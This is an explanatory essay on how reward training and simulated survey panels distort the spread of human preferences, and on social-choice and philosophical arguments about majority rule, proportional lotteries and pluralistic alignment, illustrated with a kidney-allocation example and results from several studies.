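In the last row of the table, the starting model almost always saves the older patient. After training with a penalty weight of 1, it still does so 98 percent of the time, although 70 percent of people prefer to save the younger. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for extreme cases like this, where the starting model's lopsided probabilities nearly erase one side's preference. The trained model may then consistently give either the majority's answer or the minority's. This may be one reason some models consistently choose the kidney patient most people reject.

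To see how lopsided starting models are, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B. For most pairs, the starting model gave one response nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. Length may be part of the reason, since a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a longer response is therefore usually far less probable than a shorter one. One-word answers about patients wouldn't have this problem.

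Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for varied answers. Training now maximises the average of the score minus the logarithm of the answer's probability. With two answers, the condition for the maximum becomes

d − ln(q/(1 − q)) = 0,

so the log-odds of q equal d. A human preference of 70/30 produces a model that answers 70/30, wherever the model started.

A direct version of this method worked badly on text. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary training. As with very high temperatures, this is probably because a model could write a huge number of meaningless texts, and the bonus rewards spreading probability over them too. Xiao and colleagues therefore limited the bonus to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model, and kept a penalty for the rest.

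This version came closer to the reward model's preferences, with the divergence falling from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But Llama's text became less varied, as its average entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The experiment measured agreement with the reward model, which may be a poor guide to what people prefer.

### A preference for familiar text

The people who compare answers may also favour wording that is already common. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and suggest that it comes from a general liking for what is familiar and easy to read. They write the reward as

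reward = true usefulness + α × ln(starting model's probability),

where a positive α means that people give extra credit to text the starting model finds likely. If several answers are equally useful, putting this reward into the training formula gives

trained probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β).

This has the same form as the temperature formula, so typicality bias has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + α/β), except that the effect is built into the model.

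To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had scored as equally correct, and checked whether the more typical response was rated more helpful. It usually was, and α came out at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model they used to measure typicality. At the lower value, a 70/30 split would become 79/21 with a penalty weight of 1 and 99.7/0.3 with a weight of 0.1. These splits are only illustrative, because the estimate used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

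Typical wording may be clearer as well as more familiar, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it. The bias toward typical wording also concerns how a text reads, so it may have little effect on a choice between two patients when both answers are equally ordinary sentences.

Zhang and colleagues propose a prompt that gets around the problem. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. When asked to name an American state, models kept repeating a few, such as California and Texas. But when they wrote a whole list with percentages, the percentages were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

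It isn't clear that the probabilities in the prompt help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o's coverage was 93 percent with the simple request and 78 percent with the original prompt from Zhang and colleagues. Both methods aim at variety in general or at the distribution in the training text, neither of which has to match how any group of people would choose.

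### Models whose answers vary too much

In SimBench, instruction tuning made models' predictions less varied on average, but models' answers don't always vary too little. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by the chance that two answers to the same question match. If people split 70/30 on a question, two of them give the same answer 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If a model splits 98/2, two of its answers match 96 percent of the time. The collision ratio is the model's figure divided by the human one, which here is 1.66. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much, which is called over-dispersion. On this question, a model that always gives the majority answer scores 1.72, and one that picks by a fair coin flip scores 0.86.

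The study tested four small models on three surveys, first as released and then after fine-tuning on large numbers of real people's answers. The figures are medians over thousands of combinations of a question and a demographic group.

| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 0.99–1.00 |
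| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.99–1.02 |

In the survey results, three models varied too little before fine-tuning, while the smaller Qwen was about right. When the models wrote computer programs, both Qwen models varied too much. Comparing the structure of their programs with that of human solutions to the same problems gave ratios of 0.74 for the smaller Qwen and 0.84 for the larger, where a ratio below 1 means the model varied more than people did. Fine-tuning on human programs raised these to 0.92 and 1.00, and lowered Gemma 3 4B's ratio from 1.64 to 0.97. The evidence that the Qwen models varied too much is weaker than the survey results, because fewer than half of the smaller model's original programs, and only 14 percent of the larger one's, were valid enough to compare.

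Fine-tuning on people's answers can correct errors in both directions because it has a different goal from reward training. For each human answer in the data, the model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that answer. If people split 70/30, the average loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest when q is 0.7. A model at 98 percent moves down towards 70, and a model at 55 percent moves up. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the model's and people's chances of giving matching answers can't exceed the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their distributions. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the gap is at most 0.10. Reward training offers no such assurance, because its optimum may differ from the human distribution however much data there is.

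Fine-tuning on too little data can move the ratio further from the correct value. The smaller Qwen's ratio on the General Social Survey started at 0.99 and rose as high as 2.22 with small amounts of fine-tuning data before returning to about 1. After fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 answers, all four models stayed within 10 percent of the correct ratio on every survey.

A correct collision ratio doesn't guarantee the right answers. A model that saves the older patient 70 percent of the time scores 1 against people who save the younger patient 70 percent of the time. In this study, fine-tuning also brought the models' answer distributions closer to people's, reducing the typical total variation distance from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. However, most of those people's answers were in the training data. Against people whose answers the models had never seen, the distance fell from 0.38–0.80 to 0.19–0.28.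 Some of the remaining distance was sampling error, because some combinations of question and group had as few as five of these people's answers. Training and testing used the same questions, so the results don't show how well the correction would work on new ones.

The prompt can also determine whether a model's answers vary too much or too little. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared two kinds of prompt in a study of design preferences. When the model answered as one person at a time, its answers were too uniform, with an average entropy of 0.28. When it answered as what the paper calls a mega-persona, less popular designs got too large a share, and entropy was still 0.94 after the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.2.

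Over-dispersion makes a model look milder than people. If 55 percent of a model's answers favour the younger patient, the effect of age is 0.10, compared with 0.40 for people who split 70/30. The model still favours the same patient as most people do.

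## Whether panels of simulated respondents restore the spread

A single model often gives the same answer every time, but a researcher can ask it to answer as many different people. The description of each person is a persona, the model answering as that person is a simulated respondent, and a group of simulated respondents is a panel. Argyle and colleagues (2023) made the method well known with *Out of One, Many*, in which they gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in American surveys and its answers reproduced patterns in those participants' political attitudes. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) replied in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* that simulated answers vary too little and depend on the wording of the prompt and on when the researcher runs it. Those models are long out of date, but the dispute continues with newer ones.

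In principle, a panel could remove the mismatch between one decider and a crowd. If 70 of 100 personas save the younger patient and 30 save the older, the effect of age is 0.40, as it is for people. But that figure describes how the model portrays people, not how it chooses for itself. A panel can also reach 70/30 in a way that no real population would.

### Spread within profiles and between them

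The law of total variance splits the spread of answers into two parts. If Y is an answer and X is the profile of the person giving it,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X]).

E[Var(Y | X)] is the average spread among people who share a profile, and Var(E[Y | X]) is the spread between the average answers of different profiles.

Suppose 70 of 100 people are parents, 30 have no children, and a persona specifies only whether someone is a parent. If choosing the younger patient counts as 1 and choosing the older counts as 0, a group in which a share p choose the younger patient has a variance of p(1 − p). The next table compares these 100 people with two invented panels.

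| | People | Unanimous panel | Polarised panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents choosing the younger patient | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Others choosing the younger patient | 63% | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Variance within profiles | 0.208 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance between profiles | 0.002 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Total variance | 0.210 | 0 | 0.210 |

In the unanimous panel, every persona gives the most common answer among people with its profile. Parents and non-parents both lean towards the younger patient, so 100 personas produce no more spread than one. The polarised panel exactly matches people's overall split and total variance. But its parents and non-parents differ by 100 percentage points, compared with 10 among people, so a persona's profile fully predicts its answer. If personas with the same profile always give the same answer, a panel can reach 70/30 only by exaggerating the differences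 between some groups.

Among people, the variance within profiles comes from choice noise and from lasting disagreement between people who share a profile. If everyone's response stability is 86 percent, choice noise contributes 0.86 × 0.14, or about 0.120, and lasting disagreement contributes the other 0.088. A higher sampling temperature can add noise to a persona's answers, but it can't make one simulated parent consistently disagree with another.

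### Where a panel's spread comes from

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured both parts of the variance. They built one persona from each of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts the participant had reported: their country, nine circumstances such as age and education, and how much they valued each of 21 things, such as following rules or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 of the survey's attitude questions as each persona, one question at a time.

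The researchers used the same kind of regression to predict people's answers and each model's answers from the 31 facts. The table shows the results averaged over the questions, scaled so that the total variance of people's answers is 1.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that the profile predicts | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Remaining variance | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
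| Total variance | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

Gemini's answers have 87 percent of the human spread, but the profile predicts more than three times as much variance in them as in people's answers. Gemini therefore resembles the polarised panel, which we would miss if we checked only the total spread. GPT-5-mini has too little spread overall, and most of the spread it has also comes from the profile.

Choice noise makes people harder to predict, and the survey asked each person only once, so some of the 0.81 is noise. Suchecki and Florès calculate that noise alone could explain the gap between people and GPT-5-mini on a typical question only if it made up more than three quarters of the variance in people's answers. In the patient example, noise makes up 57 percent (0.120 out of 0.210), which would explain only part of the gap.

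In a test of whether repeated questioning restores the missing variety, GPT-5-mini answered three times as each of 1,000 personas. Lasting differences between personas accounted for 82.5 percent of the variance in its answers, and changes between runs accounted for the other 17.5 percent. On the table's scale, the variance between runs was about 0.10, or 12 percent of the 0.81 that profiles leave unexplained among people.

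The averages combine questions with very different results. On whether children should learn obedience, the part of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers that the profile predicted was 1.2 times the total variance in people's answers. On interest in politics, 89 percent of GPT-5-mini's personas said they were "quite interested", compared with 33 percent of people. One person in five said they were not at all interested, but GPT-5-mini gave that answer only about once in a thousand times.

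Some answers never appear in a simulated panel. Doudkin looked for missing answers in three survey questions that let people tick several options, using personas with only four demographic facts each. In 66 of 128 combinations of a model and an option, none of up to 500 simulated respondents ticked the option. Two of five models produced no American who had visited an emergency room, although 22 percent of real respondents had. The 500 personas contained only 57 to 120 distinct descriptions, but the chance that even 57 randomly chosen Americans would include no such visitor is less than one in a million.

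The unanimous panel suggests how this can happen. If fewer than half of the people with each profile have visited an emergency room, a persona that always gives its profile's most likely answer will never report a visit.

Much richer personas can have the same problem. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions* gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area, along with each resident's earlier answers to 258 questions. When the model answered new questions as these residents, 85 percent of the personas reported walking a few times a week, compared with 16 percent of the actual residents. Every persona reported never cycling. The temperature setting of 0.3 probably reduced the variety further.

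### Which differences a panel exaggerates

When a panel exaggerates the differences between groups, it tends to do so for groups defined by facts that resemble the question. Suchecki and Florès divided the predictable part of the answers among the 31 facts. Personal values accounted for 37 percent of it for people and 70 percent for GPT-5-mini, while country accounted for 32 percent for people and 9 percent for the model.

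One question asked how personally responsible people felt for reducing climate change. How much a respondent valued nature accounted for 62 percent of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, but 25 percent in people's answers, for which country was a better predictor. The prompt may have increased the model's reliance on values, because it always listed them last, just before the question.

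Relying on a few values also makes answers to different questions more correlated. The participation ratio measures this: it would be 15 if answers to the 15 questions were uncorrelated and 1 if they were perfectly correlated. In the study, it was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. A panel could therefore have the right spread on every question and still contain the wrong combinations of opinions.

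In the Baltimore study, the panel was better at predicting which group would score higher than at predicting which questions would have large gaps. The researchers ranked the new questions by the difference between two groups, counting its direction, and compared the simulated and human rankings. The correlation was 0.88 for city and county residents, 0.68 for Black and White residents, and 0.57 for full-time workers and unemployed people. When they ranked the questions by the size of the gap alone, the correlation fell to 0.48 for city and county residents and to around zero for the other two pairs.

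For conservatives and liberals, the correlation was only 0.08, even with the direction included. But two random halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.35, because conservatives and liberals hardly differed on most of these local questions.

### Matching the total without simulating anyone

The polarised panel shows that a correct overall split can come from badly simulated groups. Doudkin found that researchers can often get closer to the correct split by asking the same models, in a single prompt with no persona, what percentage of the population would tick each option. Averaged over repeated answers, these estimates were 6.3 percentage points from the real figures, compared with 12.4 for the panels, and they were closer in all nine comparisons. A panel's match with published totals is therefore poor evidence that it simulates individuals.

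The panels improved when each persona gave the probability of ticking each option instead of ticking boxes. With an adjustment for one question's limit on the number of ticks, their average error was 5.3 points, and they beat the direct estimates in four of the nine comparisons. However, a persona that reports a 22 percent chance of an emergency visit is not behaving like a respondent, who would report whether they had made one.

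A harder test used unpublished results for three narrow demographic groups. Applying the national percentages to every group gave an average error of 7.0 points, lower than the 7.5 points for the direct estimates and 7.7 for the better of the two panel methods. A test against national totals would not reveal this failure, because a panel can match those totals without reproducing the differences between groups.

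In a later, exploratory analysis of 30 more groups, the personas' probabilities put the groups in roughly the right order but were consistently too high or too low for particular options. Doudkin used the real results from ten groups to correct each option, and tested the correction on the others. The average error fell from 6.1 to 4.4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 5.1 to 2.8 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The national percentages had an average error of about 4.9 points, so the personas contained useful information about the groups but were more accurate than the national percentages only after being corrected with human data.

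Comparing each persona with the person it describes is an even stricter test. In the European study, the personas' answers correlated with those people's answers at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A regression fitted to other people's answers, using the same 31 facts, reached 0.44. The models' answers correlated more strongly with the regression's predictions, at 0.59 and 0.55. Those predictions estimate the average answer of people with a given profile, so the simulated respondents were closer to that average than to the particular person each one described.

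### More facts, more personas and more models

*Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fuller descriptions help models simulate individuals rather than an average person. Eleven models performed four tasks, such as predicting which party a person supports, and were gradually given more of the available facts about each person, up to 200 in one task. This generally improved both the predictions of individual answers and the match with the overall distribution, but each addition helped less than the one before. In the three survey-based tasks, a fifth of the facts carried about half of the predictive information.

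For three of the models, individual accuracy and the match with the distribution moved in opposite directions in 26 percent of the steps from one level of detail to the next. For instance, Qwen3-235B predicted how people rated the effect of immigration on their country. It got more individual answers right with a quarter of the available facts than with an eighth. But the share of "quite good" answers in its predictions rose from 35 to 44 percent, although only 31 percent of people gave that answer, and its total variation distance from people's answers rose from about 0.20 to 0.22. Always guessing the most likely answer can also improve individual accuracy while worsening the match with the distribution.

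Leaving facts out of personas doesn't make their answers more varied either, even though a brief description fits many different people. Suchecki and Florès removed the three facts that most affected GPT-5-mini's answers to each question. This nearly halved the variance that the profile predicted, but the share of personas giving the most common answer rose from 45 to 55 percent.

Adding more personas reduces only sampling error. A random sample of 100 people from a population that splits 70/30 typically misses the true share by 4.6 points, and a sample of 400 by 2.3. If the personas save the younger patient 90 percent of the time on average, a larger panel's result gets closer to 90 percent, whatever the true share is. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the panels stopped improving at around 50 to 100 personas, while larger samples of real people kept getting closer to the true distribution.

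Another approach is to combine different models. Suppose three models save the younger patient 98, 95 and 17 percent of the time. Their average is 70 percent, but adding a second copy of the first model raises it to 77. The spread also depends on which models the researcher includes, and many models give similar answers to questions that divide people.

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) combined 35 models, most of them now old. They asked 2,046 people whether they agreed with statements such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and whether they thought most others would agree. From the answers, they scored each of 4,407 statements on how widely people shared a view of it and knew that others shared it. They calculated the same scores from the models' probabilities. The best single models explained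 17 percent of the variation in the human scores, while all 35 together explained 36 percent.

The ensemble explained roughly half of the variation that could be explained. Only about 23 people rated each statement, so the human scores were noisy. Scores from two random halves of the sample correlated at 0.60, which by a standard formula means that even a perfect predictor could explain only about 75 percent of the variation. But Nguyen and colleagues combined the models with a regression fitted to human scores, so the improvement came from human data as well as from the variety of models. A simple average might have done much worse.

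### Weighting and correcting a panel with human answers

Researchers can also use human data to weight the personas. If 95 of 100 personas always save the younger patient and five always save the older, a simple average gives 95/5. Giving the five a combined weight of 30 percent restores the 70/30 split. No weighting can produce that split if every persona chooses the younger patient.

The system in *Prompts to Proxies*, by Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), therefore starts by creating up to 300 personas from attributes such as political ideology and attitudes to risk, concentrating on the kinds that produce the most varied answers. It then uses 85 percent of a survey's questions to choose a smaller set of personas and weight them so that the panel's answers come close to the human percentages. On the remaining questions in a survey about science, the weighted panel's typical error was about 9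 percentage points, compared with 18 when every persona counted equally.

Across 14 American surveys, the typical error was about 12 points. It was 16 when the researchers asked a model to invent diverse personas and 17 when they used personas based on census data, even though they fitted weights to those panels in the same way. After the researchers fitted new weights to Hong Kong data, personas designed for the United States matched opinion there better, on average, than personas designed for Hong Kong. The Hong Kong personas did better more often on questions where the two populations differed most. These results suggest that a weighted panel can reproduce a population's percentages even if its personas don't resemble the people in that population.

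A different use of human data is to estimate the panel's error and subtract it. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this statistical calibration. They contrast it with checking a model on some human results and then treating its answers as interchangeable with people's in a related study. In a simple version,

estimate = H + λ(P − C),

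where H is the average answer of the people in a survey, C is the average answer of simulated respondents based on those same people, P is the average for a much larger panel, and λ is a weight.

Suppose 70 percent of 200 people choose to save the younger patient, compared with 91 percent of their simulated counterparts. In a panel of 10,000 personas, the figure is 90 percent. With λ at 1, the estimate is 70 + (90 − 91), or 69 percent. Both simulated figures are about 20 points too high, so the error cancels out. This works only if the 200 people are a random sample of the population that the larger panel represents.

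How much the panel adds depends on how well the model predicts individuals. With a very large panel and the best choice of λ, calibration multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between people's answers and those of their simulated counterparts. At Gemini's correlation of 0.28 in the European study, that factor is 0.92, so a survey of 200 people becomes about as precise as one of 217. The best λ would be about 0.3, and a λ of 1 would produce about 35 percent more variance than the 200 people alone would give. Hullman and colleagues also warn that the gains may be modest where behaviour varies a lot.

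### The case for panels and how to test them

Supporters of panels may still want researchers to study real people. Anthis and colleagues (2025), who gathered 53 studies comparing models with human subjects, are often cited for the view that simulations can help researchers design studies. A panel is fast and cheap, so researchers can use it to find a confusing task or compare many versions of an experiment before recruiting anyone. Hullman and colleagues consider this exploratory use reasonable, but argue that a study meant to confirm a claim about people needs human data and explicit statistical assumptions.

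The Baltimore study tested one such use, choosing questions for a survey. The team registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions in July 2026, before the new survey began, so the model could not have memorised the results. The simulated ranking of the questions by average answer correlated at 0.71 with the ranking from the 1,161 residents who responded. Two simple statistical forecasts based on the previous year's survey reached only about 0.2. A survey designer could therefore have used the simulated panel to spot questions that nearly everyone would answer at one end of the scale.

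The panel was less useful for finding the questions on which people disagree. Its ranking of the questions by variance had a correlation of only 0.31 with the human ranking, compared with 0.92 between two random halves of the human sample. Fine-tuning on earlier human answers raised the panel's correlation to about 0.44, but its answers still varied less than people's.

Other standards proposed in 2026 concern the composition of a panel. Doudkin recommends checking whether any answer is missing altogether and comparing the panel with a direct estimate that uses no personas. Suchecki and Florès want researchers to report the variance within profiles, the correlations between questions and the match with individuals, as well as the overall percentages. They also describe a framework by Sen and colleagues that traces errors to particular stages of a simulation.

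Kumagae and Kaneko's respondent coverage gap measures how far each real person's full set of answers is from the nearest simulated set. All six models they tested on two American surveys left some real people without a close match. In their main tests, the models did worse than a method that drew each answer separately from the human percentages, ignoring any connection between one person's answers.

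## What to match when one system decides for many people

Simulated respondents stand in for people who answer a survey, while a model that chose between kidney patients would stand in for the people who make such decisions. Dickerson and colleagues have the second use in mind when they defend comparing many answers from one model with single answers from many people. They reply to critics who find this unfair that they don't treat the model as a population. They ask whether its pattern of decisions matches the pattern people would produce, because whoever installs a model gives the same system many cases.

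Suppose 100 kidneys are available, and each must go to either a younger or an older patient. If 100 people from a population that favors the younger patient 70/30 decide one case each, the older patient gets the kidney in about 30 cases. If one majority-follower decides all 100 cases, the older patient never gets it. The majority-follower is no firmer in its preference than a person who always chooses the younger patient, but about 30 kidneys go to different patients than they would if the 100 people decided.

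It makes no difference here whether the 30 percent comes from settled disagreement or from choice noise, because older patients receive the kidneys either way. The effect on one patient can be larger. An older patient who came up against a younger one five times, with a randomly picked person deciding each time, would have an 83 percent chance of getting a kidney (1 − 0.7⁵), compared with zero if the majority-follower decided.

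The defence is therefore right about outcomes, but it doesn't show that the model has stronger preferences than a person. It also depends on comparing the model with the people or rules it would replace. The human answers came from members of the public, and the study deliberately leaves out the medical, practical and legal constraints on real kidney allocation. If a hospital already followed a written rule that favoured the younger patient, the majority-follower would change nothing.

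Dickerson and colleagues also describe differences in spread as signals of misalignment. That follows only if the system ought to reproduce the human pattern, and whether it ought to is a moral question.

### Whom each policy satisfies

One way to judge a policy is to count how many of the 100 people agree with its decision.

| Policy | People who agree, on average | How often the minority gets its way |
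|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 70 | Never |
| Hold a lottery in proportion to support | 58 | 30% of the time |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50% of the time |
| Follow each person's own view | 100 | Always |

The 58 comes from 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30. A proportional lottery has the same effect as picking one of the 100 people at random and doing what that person wants. A hospital where chance determines which doctor is on duty already has this kind of lottery, although nobody designed it.

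The last policy works only where outcomes are separable, meaning each person can have their own without affecting anyone else's. Patients can decide for themselves whether to accept a long recovery for a chance of a longer life. But when two patients need the same kidney, only one can have it, so the choice between them needs some other policy.

Of the remaining three, majority rule satisfies the most people, but if the same 30 people are in the minority every time, they lose every decision. If the minority changes from question to question, and each person is on the larger side 70 percent of the time, majority rule gives each person their way 70 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent under a proportional lottery. The case for the lottery is therefore strongest when the same people stay in the minority. They probably do on the question of which patient to save, because most people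 give the same answer when asked again.

### Rules for combining preferences

Counting how many people agree ignores how much is at stake for each of them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for their studies. Training on the users' preferences teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but a serious loss for the rest.

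Suppose that mentioning the grant makes the chatbot's answer 1 point less useful to 80 percent of students and 10 points more useful to the other 20 percent.

| What the chatbot does | Average gain per student |
|---|---|
| Never mentions the grant (majority rule) | 0 |
| Mentions it to a random 20% (proportional lottery) | 0.24 |
| Always mentions it | 1.2 |
| Mentions it only to those who benefit | 2.0 |

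Matching the 80/20 split is better than following the majority here, but much worse than always mentioning the grant. The best policy is to find out what each student needs.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on enough comparisons in effect ranks answers by Borda count, which is the same as majority rule when there are only two answers. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record whether someone gains 1 point or 10. People who know how the system works also have a reason to misreport their preferences.

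There is a good case for the Borda count when there are more than two options. In the example with five voters and four candidates, the Borda winner is the female Republican, who is every voter's second choice. The majority-follower picks the male Republican, who is the last choice of two voters. A lottery in proportion to first choices picks him 60 percent of the time and the female Democrat 40 percent of the time, so it never picks the candidate everyone finds acceptable. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by average benefit if the differences between people act like independent noise of the same kind on every option.

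Another proposal is the maximal lottery. Let m(a, b) be the share of people who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. A maximal lottery gives each option a a probability pₐ such that

Σ pₐ × q_b × m(a, b) ≥ 0

for every other lottery q, where the sum runs over all pairs of options. No other lottery can beat it in an average two-way vote.

When three equal groups have preferences that form a cycle, so that majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the maximal lottery picks each option with probability one third. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar cycle of preferences about colours. After training based on this idea, a language model named each of three colours about 33 percent of the time.

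The paper also cites a proof that maximal lotteries are the only lottery-based voting rule to satisfy the conditions set out by the economist Kenneth Arrow. When there are three or more options, a voting rule that doesn't use chance can satisfy these conditions only by making one voter a dictator.

However, maximal lotteries do nothing for the 30 people who favour the older patient. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, when one option beats all the others in two-way votes, the maximal lottery always selects it. Here m(younger, older) is 0.40, so the younger patient gets the kidney every time. The rule uses chance to settle ties and cycles, and otherwise picks the same option as the majority-follower.

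### Lotteries for patients and lotteries over opinions

Philosophers have defended lotteries for a different reason. In 1977 John Taurek argued that someone who can save either one stranger or five others may toss a coin, because that gives each of the six an equal chance of survival. Many critics replied that the number of people saved should count. Both sides were discussing what a rescuer owes to the people in danger, not how to represent the opinions of onlookers.

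John Broome's later theory has the same focus. In Broome's sense, a person has a claim to something if fairness requires that they receive it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one of them overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives the loser a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction". If one claim is slightly stronger, Broome would hold a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims.

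Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) apply this theory to algorithms in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They add that algorithms estimate people's claims from incomplete data, so always choosing the highest score ignores the uncertainty in those estimates.

Broome's lottery can differ from the split in people's answers. Suppose everyone agrees that the younger patient's claim is slightly stronger, 51 to 49. Everyone surveyed would then choose the younger patient, and a system that matched the survey would never choose the older one. Broome's lottery would choose the older patient 49 percent of the time. Someone who accepts Broome's theory therefore has a reason to object to a deterministic model, but the theory gives them no reason to want a model that reproduces a 70/30 survey split.

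Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when one claim is far stronger than another. In his example, one patient would die without a medicine and another would lose a finger. Jain and colleagues restate the objection with one patient who has a 99 percent chance of surviving if treated and another who has a 1 percent chance.

Always treating the patient with the better chance gives average survival of 99 percent in Hooker's kind of case and 51 percent when the chances are 51 and 49 percent. The weighted lottery lowers both figures by 0.98 percentage points (to 0.99² + 0.01² and 0.51² + 0.49²). Hooker's objection is therefore about the rare occasion when the patient with the much weaker claim is chosen and someone who would almost certainly have lived goes untreated. The average loss is largest, at 12.5 points, when the chances are 75 and 25 percent.

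Jain and colleagues respond by holding a lottery only among people close to the cutoff. They tested this on Swiss unemployment data, where the goal was to help people who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Half of the places went to those with the highest predicted risk, and a weighted lottery distributed the other half among the people nearest the cutoff. The share of places going to people who did stay unemployed that long fell by only 0.8 percentage points, from about 63 percent.

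In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that unequal claims call for a lottery. They note that Broome finds the weighted lottery plausible but gives no further argument for it, and that fairness may just require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. Even if Broome is right, they add, a system that uses chance isn't always closer to the ideal than one that doesn't. If the fair chances are 90 and 10 percent, always giving the good to the stronger claimant is off by 10 percentage points, while a coin toss is off by 40.

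### Noise and prejudice

People's answers also include slips that nobody should want a machine to copy, such as a tired doctor picking a patient whom the same doctor would reject the next morning. At a response stability of 86 percent, only about 22 of the 100 people actually lean towards the older patient, so a lottery meant to represent people's views should choose the older patient 22 percent of the time, not 30.

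Prejudice is a harder problem because it may be stable. Suppose 20 of 100 landlords turn down qualified tenants because of their ethnicity. A system that matched the landlords would turn down one such tenant in five, while a system that followed the majority would accept them all. If 60 of the 100 landlords were prejudiced, following the majority would mean turning them all down, which is worse than the three in five that matching would turn down. A rule against discrimination protects the tenants whatever the landlords think, which neither target does.

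Jain and colleagues argue that inconsistent human decisions are no substitute for a designed lottery. Human decisions vary, but not in proportion to the strength of people's claims, and social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on people from marginalised groups. Jain and colleagues also exclude some decisions from lotteries. A court has to establish whether each defendant is guilty, so randomising the verdict would be unjust however much judges disagree.

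*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* also acknowledges that a system matching a population would express a common but harmful opinion in proportion to its popularity. It suggests restricting the system to reasonable answers before matching the population. Someone then has to decide which answers are reasonable and which population to match. A chatbot with users all over the world has no obvious population to match.

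### Showing the range of answers or handing over the decision

Matching a distribution makes the most sense when the system's job is to model a population, for example to test a survey. For systems that advise people, the *Roadmap* describes two other kinds of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model can answer from a particular perspective on request.

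An Overton-pluralistic model asked about the two patients might explain that most people would save the younger one because of the years of life at stake, while a substantial minority would save the older one, perhaps because they had waited longer. A deterministic model could give this answer every time without hiding the disagreement. This approach suits advice better than allocation, since someone still has to choose a patient. It also risks false balance if the model presents a fringe view beside a well-supported one. The *Roadmap* suggests reducing this risk by stating how much support each answer has.

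Steerable pluralism comes closest to following each person's view. A patient who values comfort over a longer life could get advice based on that preference. The *Roadmap* warns that steering by broad groups can produce stereotypes, a problem also seen in polarised panels of simulated respondents. Steering also can't settle a conflict between two people who want the same kidney.

A system can also decide the easy cases and pass the divisive ones to people. Suppose people split 95/5 on 80 of 100 cases and 60/40 on the other 20. A system that always follows the majority changes the outcome in about 12 cases if it decides all 100 (80 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.40). If it leaves the 20 divisive cases to the people who would have decided them anyway, it changes about four, a reduction of two thirds.

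This works only if the system can identify which cases divide people. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 3,960 human decisions, including some where the person flipped a coin instead of choosing. The models learned to flip the coin more often, but not reliably in the right cases. More than 60 percent of their flips came where the human had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 percent of the human flips. If people flipped the coin in a quarter of cases, a model that flipped at random would misplace 75 percent of its flips.

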